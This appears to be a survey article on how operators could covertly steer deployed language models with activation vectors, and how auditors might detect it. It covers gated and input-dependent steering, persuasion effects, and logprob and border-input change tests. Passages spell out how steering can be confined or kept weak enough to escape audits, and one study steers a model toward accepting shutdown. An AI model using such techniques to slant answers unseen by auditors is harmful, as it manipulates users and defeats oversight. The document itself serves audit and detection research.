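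An auditor who runs a chat test at the operator's chosen strength may therefore badly misjudge what an agent's users receive. The error can be especially large for weak steering, because a small difference in the strength at which the effect begins can determine whether there is any effect at all.

### Side effects as evidence

An untargeted audit might still succeed if steering on one matter also changed behaviour that auditors routinely test, such as how a model responds to harmful requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models toward traits such as openness or sycophancy and measured how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. On plain requests, the rate usually shifted by less than 15 percentage points. When the team added standard phrases meant to get round a refusal, the rate rose by as much as 57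 points or fell by as much as 50, depending on the trait.

The shift depended on how far the steering vector pointed along the model's refusal direction, the direction in the residual stream associated with declining a request. This overlap explained at least 85% of the differences in shift between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest. The meaning of the trait predicted the shift poorly. For instance, steering toward coordination with other AI systems made the models safer.

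The effect also reached harmless requests. Qwen models refused many more of them when steered with a vector that overlapped with the refusal direction, and an auditor could detect this increase without using any dangerous prompts. When Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part from the vectors, the safety shifts usually shrank by only 15% to 25%, so an operator who knows about this side effect cannot easily eliminate it that way.

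Operators with harmless aims can cause similar changes by accident. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering vectors that reduce needless refusals or make a model follow a data format can also weaken its safety.

These experiments used steering strong enough to produce the intended trait. If the side effect shrinks in proportion to the strength, a vector that raises unsafe answers by 15 points at full strength would raise them by about 1.5 points at a tenth of it. Detecting an increase from 4% to 5.5% would take roughly 1,200 replies, and the study's test set has 100 harmful requests. Even an auditor who knows to check for unsafe answers would therefore need many replies to measure the side effect at low strength.

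Side effects can also build up over a conversation. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B to be honest or compassionate despite a malicious system prompt. Adding the same vector everywhere worked, but it harmed general ability the most and made the models repeat themselves within and across turns. Steering only the tokens where it seemed necessary caused much less repetition. Auditors should include some long conversations, because single questions would miss this sign of always-on steering.

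An operator who can also retrain the model can reduce these signs. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) found that steering Llama-2-chat-7B strongly enough to make it safer could lower its score by about one point on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation quality. They compared this drop to the effect of halving the computing power used to train the model. After they trained the model to give nearly its original output on ordinary prompts even while steered, the score fell by only 1.5%, and steering still worked against the attacks it was meant to stop. Their aim was benign, but the result means normal performance on a standard benchmark is weak evidence against steering. The retraining does, however, leave a changed weight file.

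### The same vector can do different things at different strengths

So far, a stronger push has produced more of the same effect. An auditor who relied on this might take a suspicious vector from an operator's files, increase its strength until the effect was obvious, and conclude that the weak version did the same thing on a smaller scale.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that this inference can fail. Hewitt used optimisation to find a single vector that steers a language model for four tasks, with each of four strengths steering for one task alone. One of the tasks was writing in a negative tone. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third.

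This is consistent with the small-push formula, which describes what happens close to zero. But auditors cannot assume how far the simple behaviour extends, so they should test a vector at the strength the operator used, and test vectors together if the operator combined them.

Hewitt deliberately searched for these vectors, so the experiment does not estimate how often ordinary vectors behave this way. The commonly used difference-of-means vectors may be less likely to do so, though Hewitt doubts that they are any more natural than optimised ones. An operator trying to mislead an inspector could choose either kind.

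### How far slanted answers move people's opinions

An operator gains little by shifting a model's answers unless those answers influence people. Several randomised experiments have tested whether slanted text has this effect, though none used steering vectors.

The largest effects come from models that researchers told to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a chatbot. With GPT-4o, a conversation moved them 2.94 percentage points (41%) further than a single written message did, which implies shifts of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found a similar shift from written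 policy messages, 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

Changes in opinion may not predict what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Auditors estimating harm should therefore not rely on opinion surveys alone.

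Covert steering would more often look like a helpful model with a slant than an open attempt at persuasion. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) had American Democrats and Republicans discuss political topics with a chatbot that was liberal, conservative or neutral, without telling them which. Their opinions and decisions moved toward the chatbot's bias, even when that bias opposed their party.

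In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), 312 Trump supporters talked with models that leaned toward Biden. Afterwards, 58 were less favourable to Trump, by 16.4 points on average, and 15 were more favourable, by 10.4 points. If the rest did not move, the average change was about 2.5 points against Trump. Some of those who became more favourable had noticed the slant, and one complained that the AI "sounded like a democrat". A subtler slant might provoke less of this backlash, but it would presumably also persuade less.

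Slanted writing suggestions can also shift people's opinions. In two experiments reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 participants wrote about social issues with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that attitudes shifted by about half a point on a five-point scale, and that the shift occurred even among people who did not accept the suggestions. Most participants did not recognise the bias.

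Language models can influence readers even without instructions to take a side. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with summaries of historical events. Such summaries can shift readers' social and political opinions, according to *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Yale University's press release on the study. This is probably the closest comparison to weak steering, because readers were looking for information and the text was not written to persuade them.

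Warning users about a bias has had mixed results. It did not help in the autocomplete experiments. But in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a survey experiment with 2,144 Americans, a chatbot was less persuasive when participants had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party. When steering is covert, users get no warning and so lack even this limited protection.

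These effect sizes don't apply directly to a push that is too weak to detect, because everyone in the biased condition of the experiments received slanted text. If an operator shifts how often a model gives an answer by half a percentage point, only one reply in 200 changes. If each changed reply moves its reader's opinion by 10 points, about as much as a deliberately persuasive conversation does, the average opinion among all readers moves by 0.05 points. Even the shift from 50% to 55%, which is usually detectable with 620 answers, would move the average by only half a point.

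This estimate treats each reply as either changed or unchanged, but a weak push could also slightly alter the wording of many replies. Repeated use could also increase the total effect. Still, a weak always-on push looks like a poor way to change public opinion. It makes more sense for product recommendations, where each answer matters separately and 5 million redirected purchases are valuable even if no customer's general views change. To get effects close to those in the persuasion experiments, an operator would have to steer much harder. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence on the steered questions would then be large enough that an auditor who asked those questions could detect it.

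## How is steering confined to one topic?

An operator who steers a model hard enough to change people's minds can escape notice only if auditors never ask the affected questions, so the steering has to leave almost all other answers unchanged. Researchers have published two ways of doing this, mostly to make models refuse dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones. The first is a gate that switches the steering on when a detector recognises the topic. The second calculates the push from the input, so that ordinary inputs produce a push close to zero.

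### A gate made from a second vector

Lee and colleagues call their topic-based refusal system Conditional Activation Steering (CAST). Adding a refusal vector to every input made their models refuse nearly everything, so CAST also uses a condition vector, the direction in the residual stream associated with the trigger topic.

When a prompt arrives, the software reads the residual stream at one layer and finds the part of it that lies along the condition vector. It then calculates the cosine similarity between the whole stream and that part. This score is 1 if the stream points entirely along the condition vector and 0 if the two are at right angles. If the score crosses a threshold, the software adds the steering vector (which Lee and colleagues call the behaviour vector) while the model writes the whole reply. Otherwise it adds nothing. In symbols,

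h′ = h + f·αv

where f is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is shut.

Suppose the stream had only two numbers, the condition vector were (1, 0) and the threshold were 0.5. A stream of (3, 4) has length 5, of which 3 lies along the condition vector, so its score is 3/5, or 0.6, and the gate opens. A stream of (1, 4) scores about 0.24, so the gate stays shut. (The real method also squashes the projected part before comparing.) Reversing the comparison opens the gate on everything except the topic, and the team used this to restrict a model to a single subject.

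To build a gate for harmful requests in general, the team contrasted 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. They then tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. Without steering, one of the models, Hermes 2 Pro, refused 19% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones. With always-on steering, it refused 98% of the harmful prompts but also 92% of the harmless ones. With the gate, it refused 83% of the harmful prompts and 2.4% of the harmless ones.

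These figures give a rough estimate of the gate's error rates. Always-on steering raised refusals of harmless prompts by about 91 percentage points and gated steering raised them by 1.4, which implies that the gate opened on about 1.5% of harmless prompts. Across the seven models, the same calculation gives between 0.3% and 7%. In six of the models, the gate missed an estimated 17% to 24% of harmful prompts. The seventh already refused so many harmful prompts that the calculation is uninformative. These estimates assume that the prompts the gate got wrong were otherwise typical.

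### Finer gates

CAST applies either the full push or none. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) instead vary the strength of the push in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*. They trained a probe at each layer, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to tell 32 toxic sentences from 32 ordinary ones. At every token, the software multiplies the push by the probability the probe outputs. They illustrate this with a vector that makes a model write about pears. With always-on steering, the model writes about pears whatever the prompt, while with the scaled version it does so only when the prompt concerns fruit. The team aimed to reduce toxic output, but they acknowledge that others could use the method for censorship.

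*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) added gates for single dimensions, the individual numbers that make up the residual stream. A fixed gate excludes every dimension whose values do not reliably differ between toxic and ordinary text. At each token, a second gate allows steering of a remaining dimension only if its current value is more typical of toxic text than of ordinary text. For example, if a dimension averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on ordinary text, with the same spread, the software steers it only when its value is above 1.

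These gates work on top of CAST or the probe. On Gemma-3 4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.52% with the probe alone, and 0.48% with the probe and the dimension gates together. Both steered results stayed within the same limit on lost general ability. The team also used the gates to suppress everyday subjects such as football and church. As such gates improve, auditors can rely less on strong steering causing obvious damage elsewhere.

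*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) describes a method meant to make a small model accept being shut down in simulated scenarios where it must choose between stopping and continuing. The software steers the model only if a classifier decides that the prompt concerns shutdown and the model prefers to continue. It tries five strengths in increasing order and keeps the first that reverses the choice without shifting much probability to invalid answers. If none works, the model gives its unsteered answer.

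On held-out scenarios, the classifier correctly flagged 72 of 96 shutdown cases and wrongly flagged 8 of 96 others. Steering then changed only 2 of the 84 answers it could have changed, and none of the 192 answers to unrelated tasks. Both changed answers were close calls, because the model had already accepted shutdown when the same two options appeared in the opposite order. Steering made the answers agree across the two orders, so an auditor checking for inconsistency as a sign of tampering would have found less of it in the steered model.

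### A push that ordinary inputs barely produce

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, do without a detector. Their software multiplies the residual stream by a matrix Δ and adds the result:

h′ = h + αΔh

Δ is constructed so that Δh is close to the refusal vector for a malicious prompt and close to zero for a benign one. This relies on the null space of the benign prompts, which is the set of directions in which their residual streams have no component.

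Suppose the stream has three numbers and the third is always zero on benign prompts, as in (2, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 0). A matrix that multiplies the refusal vector by the third number and ignores the other two adds nothing on either prompt. On a malicious prompt whose third number is 1, it adds the whole refusal vector. The added vector can therefore be large and point in any direction, because the restriction applies only to which numbers the matrix uses.

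The residual streams of real benign prompts have some component in every direction, so the team collected about 14,000 of these prompts and treated the directions with the smallest components as empty. To check this approximation, they measured how much of a new benign prompt's residual stream, by squared length, lay in the other directions. The share was 96% to 99%, depending on the layer, and the remainder could still produce a small push.

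The approximation depends heavily on having enough examples. With only 3,000 benign prompts, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 58% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, down from 91%. Leaving out all mathematics examples had a much smaller effect, lowering scores on mathematics tests by at most four points. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that also take images.

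Applying the same idea to a fixed, always-on vector, by removing every part of it that affects ordinary text, can remove the steering too. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found this in *Don't Lose Focus*, where they steered a model's queries, the vectors it compares with the "keys" of earlier tokens to select which tokens to draw on. They removed from the steering vector the main directions in which keys vary on ordinary tasks. Removing directions that accounted for only 20% of the variation eliminated most of the steering effect.

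A more selective correction worked much better. It removed only the parts of the vector that drew attention away from the few tokens the model relied on most. This kept over 95% of the steering effect and cut the performance loss to between a fifth and a seventh of its previous size, but the rest of the vector stayed active on ordinary text. The experiment suggests that a fixed vector with a narrow effect may be hard to make, though it does not rule one out, because it covered queries rather than the residual stream.

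### What each method leaves on unrelated text

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared several methods for reducing toxicity in Qwen 2.5 7B. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

| Method | Toxicity | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
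| No steering | 29.4% | 10.66 | 74.2% |
| CAST | 11.1% | 11.12 | 74.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 16.3% | 11.08 | 72.7% |
| Probe with a difference-of-means vector | 9.8% | 11.02 | 73.0% |

The perplexities are similar partly because the team chose settings for each method that allowed a rise of up to 5%, but the increases have different causes. CAST changes nothing when its gate is shut, so its whole increase must come from Wikipedia text on which the gate wrongly opened. The probe never outputs exactly zero, and AlphaSteer's matrix rarely does, so these two methods slightly alter nearly every sentence.

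When the push is small, this residue is very hard to detect because divergence grows with the square of the push. If a probe outputs 0.05 on unrelated text, the text receives 5% of the push and about 0.25% of the divergence. A push that would move an answer's probability from 50% to 60% at full strength would then move it to only 50.5%, and detecting that shift would take about 62,000 answers.

A steered model can give the same reply as the unsteered model even when some residue of the steering remains. In an example from Sheng and colleagues, a model with AlphaSteer begins its advice on wrapping a present with the same words as the unsteered model. But the team always took the most probable token instead of sampling, so the text would change only if the steering changed which token was most probable. An auditor with access to logprobs might still see a difference.

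The residual effect can improve some measures of a model's performance and worsen others. In experiments by Fereidouni and colleagues, the probe lowered Gemma-3's Wikipedia perplexity from 16.06 to 15.76, an improvement, while the average probability of the correct MMLU answer fell from 0.586 to 0.573. Auditors should therefore test for changes in both directions.

Steering can avoid both the small residue and the sudden jump. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) describes a push that is exactly zero when the input lies on the safe side of a boundary and grows gradually on the other side. An auditor would find no effect on the safe side and only a weak one just past the boundary.

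### Why a gate is different from a weak push

On a prompt that leaves the gate fully shut, the served model is the original one, so the divergence is exactly zero. To find the average over all traffic, weight the divergence on each prompt by how often users send it. Only the prompts that open the gate contribute, which leaves

average divergence = s × D

where s is the share of inputs that open the gate and D is the average divergence on those inputs.

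The average divergence is a poor guide to how easily an auditor can detect the steering. In the earlier example, a push of 1.61 nats on one prompt in a thousand averaged 0.0016 nats. An always-on push that caused a divergence of 0.0016 nats on every prompt would have the same average, and an auditor could probably detect it by asking any one question about 1,900 times. With the gated push, asking an off-topic question 1,900 times would reveal nothing, but asking an on-topic question five times would usually be enough. The steered model says "yes" 99% of the time, so it would give five in a row in 95% of such tests, compared with 3% for the unsteered model, which says "yes" 50% of the time.

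### Gates that open by mistake

The calculation so far ignores gate errors. Let t be the trigger topic's share of traffic, m the rate at which the gate misses the topic, and f the rate at which it opens on other prompts. The average becomes

average divergence = t(1 − m)·D₁ + (1 − t)f·D₂

where D₁ is the divergence when the gate opens correctly and D₂ the divergence when it opens by mistake.

If the topic is rare, the gate can open wrongly more often than correctly. Suppose one prompt in a thousand concerns the topic and the gate, as estimated above for Hermes 2 Pro, misses 19% of those prompts and wrongly opens on 1.5% of the others. Out of 1,000 prompts, it would open correctly on fewer than one, on average, and wrongly on about 15. An auditor sampling ordinary traffic would find the gate open on about one prompt in 63, and about 95% of the prompts that opened it would be unrelated to the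 topic.

Whether the auditor would notice a false firing depends on the vector. A refusal to answer a geography question is obvious, but a push toward one company's products may not visibly change the answer. Commercial gates may also be much more accurate. Anthropic estimated that its hidden Fable 5 safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, which implies a false-firing rate of at most 0.03%, about a tenth of the lowest rate estimated for CAST.

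The low rates for CAST may be too optimistic, because the harmless test prompts came from the same dataset as the harmless examples used to build the gate. When Sheng and colleagues tried CAST on other kinds of text, three models scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems. Without steering, the same models had solved 79% to 96% of the easier set. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gate's scores for most of the mathematics problems fell on the side that triggers a refusal.

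An auditor would probably not have predicted the collapse in mathematics. The same gate barely affected harmless questions with alarming words: Llama still answered 90% of them, compared with 92% when unsteered. An auditor who tested only prompts that resembled harmful requests would have missed the gate's most obvious error. The mathematics result comes from the developers of a competing method, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues saw no such collapse on MMLU when they set up CAST for toxicity. The failure is therefore probably specific to certain gates and not a general problem with CAST, but it is a good reason to include unrelated subjects in an audit.

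### Rewording, neighbouring topics and other languages

Missed triggers also help an auditor, because they produce pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing but are treated differently. Sheng and colleagues tested the methods on harmful requests in various disguises. One disguise, called AIM, tells the model to play a character with no moral limits. Qwen2.5-7B refused 25% of these requests both with and without CAST, so CAST apparently failed to trigger on nearly all of them. Under another disguise, the model refused every request with CAST but only 4% without it.

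AlphaSteer missed fewer requests, but it still missed some. Llama-3.1-8B refused every request written in code when the refusal vector was always on, and 63% of them when AlphaSteer calculated the steering from the input.

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests where an intervention's effect stops. It uses 400 harmful requests that particular models had answered. Each request has 19 variants with the same intent, including paraphrases, translations, misspellings and changes of punctuation, and ten harmless neighbours. Five of the neighbours keep the request's sentence structure, and five reuse its alarming words in an innocent question. A well-confined intervention should make the model refuse the original and its variants but answer all ten neighbours.

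In tests of CAST, AlphaSteer and two other steering methods on four models, methods that blocked most of the harmful prompt variants could still cause severe over-refusal of similar harmless prompts, even when MMLU scores hardly changed. A normal benchmark score is therefore weak evidence against gated steering too. The tests measured refusals, which are easy to count, and a slant in the wording of answers would be harder to measure this way.

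Some topics are harder than others to separate from related ones. Lee and colleagues found that restricting a model to one subject worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions. Across their categories, it worked better the more a category's meaning differed from the others. Steering that is meant to apply only to a subject that overlaps with many others, such as legal advice, is therefore likely to affect answers to questions that users and auditors ask for unrelated reasons.

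Translating a prompt may help an auditor less than rewording it. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) trained gates that set the steering strength from the current residual stream. Their vectors for behaviours such as humour and refusal came from English text alone but worked in all nine languages tested. The gates also worked in six languages absent from their training, including Hindi and Czech. These gates adjust strength and do not detect topics, but the result suggests that a model represents many concepts in similar ways across languages. A topic gate built from English examples might therefore also open on a French question. If so, an auditor could not find the steering simply by comparing answers across languages, but an audit in one language could reveal steering in others.

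Unsteered models can respond very differently to two similar prompts, so such a difference alone does not establish that a gate exists. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, unsteered Gemma-2-9b failed to comply fully with 18% of the harmless questions that sound dangerous. The difference is evidence of a gate only if an unsteered reference copy does not show it on the same two prompts.

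## Can tests of a model's outputs catch a push that is always on?

An auditor looking for an always-on push does not have to guess a trigger topic. Researchers have built several tests for a closely related problem, detecting whether a company has quietly changed the model behind its service. The least sensitive one compares samples of text. Two others use only the first token of each reply. One of these tracks the token's logprobs, and the other uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely. In principle, all three can detect an always-on steering vector, and the last two might do so cheaply. But they all need a record of the unsteered model's outputs, and nobody appears to have published a trial of them on steering vectors.

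### Comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a test in which the auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy. If the two are the same model, replies from different sources should be as similar as replies from the same source. The test measures similarity by counting the positions where two replies have the same token. It adds the average count within each source and subtracts twice the average count across sources. The result should be close to zero if nothing has changed, and a permutation test (the random splitting described earlier) gives the p-value.

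Suppose every reply is one word, and the probability of "yes" is 50% for the reference copy and 60% for the steered model. Two reference replies match with probability 0.50, two steered replies match with probability 0.52, and a reference reply matches a steered reply with probability 0.50. The statistic is 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02. If steering raises "yes" only to 55%, the statistic is 0.005. Halving the shift cuts the signal to a quarter, just as it does when the auditor counts answers.

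For longer replies, the statistic adds up the squared differences in token probabilities at each position, so it can miss a change in which words appear together. For example, one model might always give two products the same rating, while another always gives them opposite ratings. If both models use "good" and "bad" equally often at each position, the test does not detect the difference.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on five models, using the openings of 25 Wikipedia paragraphs as prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect compressed weights or a watermark (a hidden pattern in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text). Its power was much lower when the only change was storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32.

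The watermark is the closest thing in this experiment to always-on steering, because it raises the logits of selected tokens throughout the reply. But it raises them by 2.5, which would increase an answer's probability from 50% to about 92%. Increasing it from 50% to 55% takes a rise of 0.2 in the answer's logit relative to the alternatives.

A second experiment is more encouraging for an auditor who does not know what the operator is steering towards. The team fine-tuned a Llama model on code and then tested it on the Wikipedia prompts. After one pass through 1,000 training examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. However, this kind of fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, while a steering vector adds a single direction at one or a few layers, so the effects of steering may spread less widely.

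### Comparing logprobs

Most of the noise in a text comparison comes from the random draw of each token. Chauvin and colleagues' logprob test avoids that draw by comparing logprobs instead. The auditor sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output, and records the logprobs that the service returns for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The auditor repeats this about ten times on each side and averages each token's logprob within each side. The test statistic is the absolute difference between the two sides' averages, averaged over tokens. A permutation test again gives the p-value.

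For example, the push that moves "yes" from 50% to 55% raises the logprob of "yes" by about 0.1 and lowers that of "no" by about 0.1. If logprobs from identical requests vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration, an auditor who can read them could detect the push with about 12 requests to each side. An auditor who can only count answers would need about 1,240 from each side.

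The choice of prompt hardly mattered in the team's experiments. They compared 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, did only about 1% better than the single letter "x". But these experiments tested changes to the weights, not steering vectors. A steering vector could strongly affect product recommendations but barely change the first token after "x", in which case the auditor would need a better prompt.

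### How small a change the tests can detect

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare the tests on small changes. It produces 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, removing a fraction of its weights (pruning) or adding random noise to the weights. The changes range from a single fine-tuning step to removing every weight the pruning method can reach. The team applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 altered versions.

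They scored each test by its area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the test gives a larger gap for a randomly chosen comparison with an altered model than for a randomly chosen comparison between two samples from the original. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The costs below are for testing one service every hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Test | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
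|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

Logprob tracking may not be more accurate overall than a short algebra exam, since their confidence intervals overlap, but it is more than 2,000 times cheaper. The averages depend on which changes the benchmark includes, and the gap is wider for some of them. Logprob tracking reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra exam did so only when one in 16 was removed, and equality testing only when half were.

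All three tests did worse on LoRA, a form of the parameter-efficient fine-tuning described earlier. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to LoRA changing the weights less. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

LoRA is probably a better guide to steering than the other variants because, like steering, it makes a structured change instead of disturbing every weight. But the comparison is loose, since the LoRA updates in the benchmark are small because the training was brief, while an operator can choose any strength for a steering vector.

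### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Roughly three-quarters of services on OpenRouter do not return logprobs, which makes tests of their outputs less sensitive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recovers much of the lost sensitivity by using "border inputs", prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied.

The method relies on temperature, a setting that many services let the user choose. The software divides the logits by the temperature before softmax turns them into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely token more heavily. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the top token, so an ordinary prompt gives the same first token every time. But if two tokens tie for the top, both keep appearing when the prompt is repeated, and a tiny push can make one of them disappear.

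The team derived a signal-to-noise ratio that determines how well the best possible test can detect a small change:

SNR² = hᵀJᵀΣJh / τ²

Here τ is the temperature, h is the direction in which the model's parameters change, and J is the rate at which each logit responds, so Jh lists the logit changes for a parameter change of size one. The matrix Σ converts these into the variance in the Fisher formula, computed at temperature τ. For a parameter change of size ε, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power needs about 6.2/(ε² × SNR²) answers. At τ = 1, this equals the earlier rule of 3.1 divided by the KL divergence.

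If there are only two tokens, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and the change moves one logit by d relative to the other, the variance is p(1 − p)d². When the tokens tie, p is ½ at every temperature, so the variance stays at d²/4 and its ratio to τ² grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. When they do not tie, the probability of the less likely token shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls, much faster than τ² does, so the ratio falls to zero.

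The next table shows the effect of a push that raises "yes" by 0.2 relative to "no". The two answers start tied in the middle column, and "no" starts ahead by 1 in the last column.

| Temperature | Share of "yes", tied prompt | Share of "yes", "no" ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 55% | 27% → 31% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 88% | 0.005% → 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 50% → almost 100% | 0% → 0% |

On the tied prompt, the auditor needs about 620 answers to detect the push at a temperature of 1 but only about eight at 0.1. On the other prompt, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the number from about 740 to more than 10,000, and at 0.01 no practical number of answers would be enough.

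To find border inputs, the auditor sends many one-token prompts at a temperature of zero, three times each, and keeps those that give more than one answer. The auditor then collects 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference. For each later check, the auditor collects only three answers per prompt. If two answers to a prompt are equally likely, all three will match by chance a quarter of the time, but this happens on all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000.

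On an expanded version of the TinyChange benchmark with nine models, border-input tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Equality testing at temperature zero reached 0.61 at a similar cost, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year. Border-input tracking came close to logprob tracking but did not beat it, so logprobs are still the better choice for an auditor who can get them.

### Does the theory cover a steering vector?

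The theory concerns changes to a model's parameters, and a steering vector leaves the weight file alone. But a constant vector has the same effect as a changed parameter. The output layer computes the logits as Wr + b, where r is the vector that reaches it and b is a fixed list of numbers called the bias. If the operator adds u to r, the logits become

W(r + u) + b = Wr + (b + Wu)

A push that is always on produces the same output as changing the model's bias from b to b + Wu, a kind of change the theory allows for.

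For a vector added at an earlier layer, the rate at which the logits change in response to a push at that layer again replaces W. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this approximation for small pushes on any prompt, so the signal-to-noise formula still applies, with the resulting logit changes replacing Jh.

The push must also change the two tied logits by different amounts, because raising both equally preserves the tie. Chauvin and colleagues show that a random change to the parameters almost certainly meets this condition. A steering vector is not random, but one meant to promote a company would be unlikely to change both logits by exactly the same amount, because the tied tokens are arbitrary and the prompts are meaningless.

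If the vector moves one tied token by only 0.002 relative to the other, however, a temperature of 0.01 turns a 50/50 split into only 55/45, and the auditor again needs 620 answers. Even at temperature zero, sensitivity is limited in practice. Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, and the team attributes the many they found to rounding and small variations between runs. Lowering the temperature removes neither, so a push much smaller than this noise could leave the answers looking tied.

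These calculations suggest that testing with border inputs could detect some pushes far too weak to find by counting ordinary answers. TinyChange covers only fine-tuning, pruning and noise, and no published study since appears to have run any of the three tests on steering vectors. The experiment would be easy on an open model, by adding the same vector at a range of strengths and recording the weakest strength each test can detect.

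### What the tests have found on live services

The tests have found many differences on commercial services, but nobody has traced any of them to steering. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and flagged 11 whose outputs differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some services' outputs differed from the original model's more than a completely different model's would have.

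The problem is worse among "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of the services by fingerprinting, which matches a model's replies to those of known models. Eleven failed, including two advertised as GPT-5 that looked more like GLM-4, a small open model.

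Zhang and colleagues also measured the tests' error rates on servers they had set up with known models. Equality testing missed 18.67% of substitutions and raised false alarms on 4.67% of honest servers. Fingerprinting missed only 5% of substitutions. But these substitutions replaced one whole model with another. Fingerprinting would probably be little help against weak steering, because a steered model would usually still match the original model's fingerprint. Equality testing is also unlikely to be reliable against weak steering, since it missed nearly one in five whole-model swaps.

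Chauvin and colleagues used logprob tracking to monitor 189 services hourly for more than four months. They reported 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. When they asked four of the providers about earlier cases, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

This monitoring was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. To avoid false alarms, the team reported a change only when the average difference in logprobs exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A push from 50% to 60% changes the two logprobs by only about 0.2 each. The live monitor would have missed it, so the lack of an alarm at a provider is weak evidence that nobody was steering.

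Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 services for border inputs and found at least one on 78% of them. An earlier search also found them on closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team monitored 53 services for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. Hourly checks would cost $0.52 a year per service. One host, Together AI, confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

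The method does not work on every service. Two services hid the model's reasoning, so the auditor could not see the first token it produced. Others may accept a temperature setting but ignore it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) checked 36 services and found that six appeared to do this. Providers can also make short tests more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there.

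### Alarms with ordinary causes

A sensitive test also detects ordinary changes, such as new hardware. *KBF* (2026) notes that differences in prompts, sampling settings and serving software can alter both the distribution of replies and a model's fingerprint. Faults can also alter both. According to Chauvin and colleagues, bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks.

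The logprob monitor reported about 0.86 changes per service per year, even with its strict threshold. The border-input study's eight changes amount to about 2.4 per service per year, although it covered different services and a much shorter period. If covert steering is rare, nearly all such alarms will have other causes.

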